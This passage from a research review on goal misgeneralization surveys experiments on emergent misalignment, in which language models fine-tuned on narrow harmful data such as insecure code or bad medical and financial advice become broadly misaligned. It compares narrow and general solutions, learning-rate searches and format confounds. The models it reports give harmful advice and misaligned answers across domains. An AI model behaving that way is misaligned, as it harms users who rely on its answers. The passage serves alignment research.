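An agent in CoinRun might also go right because it can't recognize a coin away from the wall, and so can't pursue it. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, raised this difficulty for the early examples in general. They establish how systems behave but not what goal, if any, the systems have learned, and it is often hard to tell a wrong goal from a missing capability.

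Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that their CoinRun agent didn't represent the coin at all. They trained two helpers to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert that could fetch coins. One helper received the game image, and the other received only the agent's internal features. The image-based helper called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The feature-based helper called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often were.

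If the agent's features had contained the coin's position, the second helper would have had a strong incentive to use it. This is indirect evidence that the features lacked the position, since the helper might have missed information that was there. Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible to them, so they may have detected it to some extent.

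Simplicity could explain why an agent has no concept of coins, but so could the plainer possibility that nothing in training rewarded the agent for noticing them. The objection about perception is weaker for Keys and Chests, because the agent could clearly recognize and open chests.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models already have most of the relevant concepts before fine-tuning, so failed perception is a less likely explanation of what they learn. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it misbehave in others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that researchers first discovered this by accident after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. Researchers later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

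If the fine-tuning data contain only bad answers to medical questions, at least two objectives fit them, which are to give bad answers about medicine but behave normally otherwise, and to give bad answers in general. The first adds an exception to the original model's behaviour, so an argument from simplicity would favour the second if the model already represents bad behaviour compactly.

#### The narrow and the general solution

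Turner and Soligo, in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, compared these two solutions. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. To get a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, they had to penalize changes in its answers in other domains, measured by KL divergence from the original model. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and when they added enough good advice to prevent this, it barely learned to give bad medical advice.

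| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

They then compared the solutions in three set-ups: LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations at one layer. To test *efficiency*, they scaled each solution's parameters up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one in every set-up, usually with a smaller parameter norm. To test *stability*, they replaced part of each solution with random noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level.

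When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one. (Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually had the opposite effect, which they found unsurprising because the penalty pushes strongly against general misalignment.)

In a PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian prior centred on the unmodified chat model, a smaller weight norm lowers the KL term directly, and greater tolerance of noise lowers it further by allowing a wider Gaussian. The bound on the loss for new medical questions should therefore be tighter for the generally misaligned model than for the narrow one. Here the smaller norm goes with the behaviour people would least want, unlike in Ge and colleagues' experiment, where it went with the behaviour they wanted.

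#### Simplicity or a better fit

The general solution was simpler by these measures, but it also fitted the training data better. Gradient descent could therefore have reached it just by reducing the loss, without any preference for simplicity.

It isn't obvious why a broader rule should fit narrow data better. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team suggested that the narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that this test sometimes fails. A few confident failures can raise the average loss considerably. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.55. The narrow model gives it 0.6 on 98% of medical questions, but only 0.001 on the 2% that it doesn't recognize as medical. The narrow model's average loss is then about 0.64 nats, against 0.60 for the general model, even though it does better on nearly every question.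 Another commenter doubted this explanation because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions.

A third commenter pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Learning to act as if under that instruction may be easier than learning to act as if under a longer, conditional one. This is close to using prompt length as a measure of description length, but nobody measured the lengths of the two instructions.

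Training repeatedly on very few examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for rank 32, could also produce a narrowly misaligned model, though that model gave bad medical advice much less often. This is hard to explain by a preference for simpler solutions alone, since that preference should have had more influence when there was so little evidence to outweigh it. Memorizing four answers may be simpler still, but that is an explanation chosen after seeing the result.

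*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from FAR.AI, tested whether the limited capacity of LoRA adapters forces models to become broadly misaligned. If limited capacity were the only cause, high-rank adapters should have avoided the problem, but they still produced statistically significant misalignment. The results were noisy, partly because models with lower loss more often answered in code, which the graders rated as less coherent and often excluded.

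#### Searching for another solution

Turner and Soligo's narrow solution had a higher loss than the general one. There could still be a third kind of solution that fits the harmful data as well as the general one but does less damage elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for one by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly lowered the rate and then raised it. Raising the rate can move a model from one solution to another.

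They searched the results for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. With at least 200 test questions, the largest advantage in behaviour was about 1.5 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With only 24 questions it was about 10 to 19 points, so most of the apparent differences were probably noise. On 320 questions about harmful topics, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so models that learned the financial data less well tended to behave better elsewhere.

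This result makes it less likely, but doesn't rule out, that this model could easily have reached an equally good and better-behaved solution on this dataset. The training losses under different schedules were very similar, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same solution. They also didn't measure the complexity of the solutions, so their failure to find an alternative can't show that training produced the general solution because it was simple.

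#### Surface features of the data

Experiments that present two objectives may also contain unintended clues. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then on good advice for the same questions, and then on the bad advice again. The first stage reproduced emergent misalignment. In the second, 40 examples of good advice were enough to make the model behave well, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice.

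But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again, and the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. Someone who compared the complexity of "good advice" and "bad advice" in the first version would have missed the difference in length, which strongly affected the outcome. The result casts more doubt on claims about realignment than on Turner and Soligo's comparison, in which both solutions were trained on the same bad medical advice.

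Li and colleagues found an even larger effect of format. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that the user asks for a function and the function contains the bad advice. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and turned the insecure-code dataset into ordinary requests for advice. Changing the format but not the content lowered the rate of misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 52.5%. If simplicity explains this, the relevant description length must depend on the format of the examples as well as their meaning.

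#### Distance as a rival predictor

Li and colleagues propose a different predictor, the similarity between a new prompt and the fine-tuning data, measured before fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's activations for each prompt and measured their distance from the average activations for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model rate the harmfulness of its answers to 822 user prompts.

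The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that gave the best correlation, so they overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer. Open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to three of the four datasets, which may explain some of the correlation.

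Still, this measurement can be made before training, whereas Turner and Soligo had to train both solutions before comparing them. It also suggests that "misbehave only on medicine" and "misbehave everywhere" are too coarse to describe what the models learned, since the misbehaviour fades with distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

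Distance and simplicity may be related. If networks prefer functions that change little between similar inputs, then misbehaviour should spread to nearby prompts first. But nobody has tested whether distance or simplicity better predicts where misbehaviour spreads when their predictions differ.

### What the designs allow about simplicity

A fair test of whether simplicity predicts which objective a network learns would compare objectives that fit the training data equally well, using a complexity measure chosen before training. None of these experiments does both. Elliott and colleagues specified their measure and predicted the direction of change in advance, but their agent earned more reward by switching objectives. Turner and Soligo measured the norms after training, and their two solutions had different losses. The other experiments didn't compare the complexity of the objectives.

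The choice of measure matters even within Turner and Soligo's experiment. The general solution is a smaller change to the chat model than the narrow solution by parameter norm, but a larger one by behaviour, since its answers diverged from the chat model's about twice as much, even on medical questions. Predicting that the model would learn the solution with the smaller change would have been correct only if change was measured by the norm.
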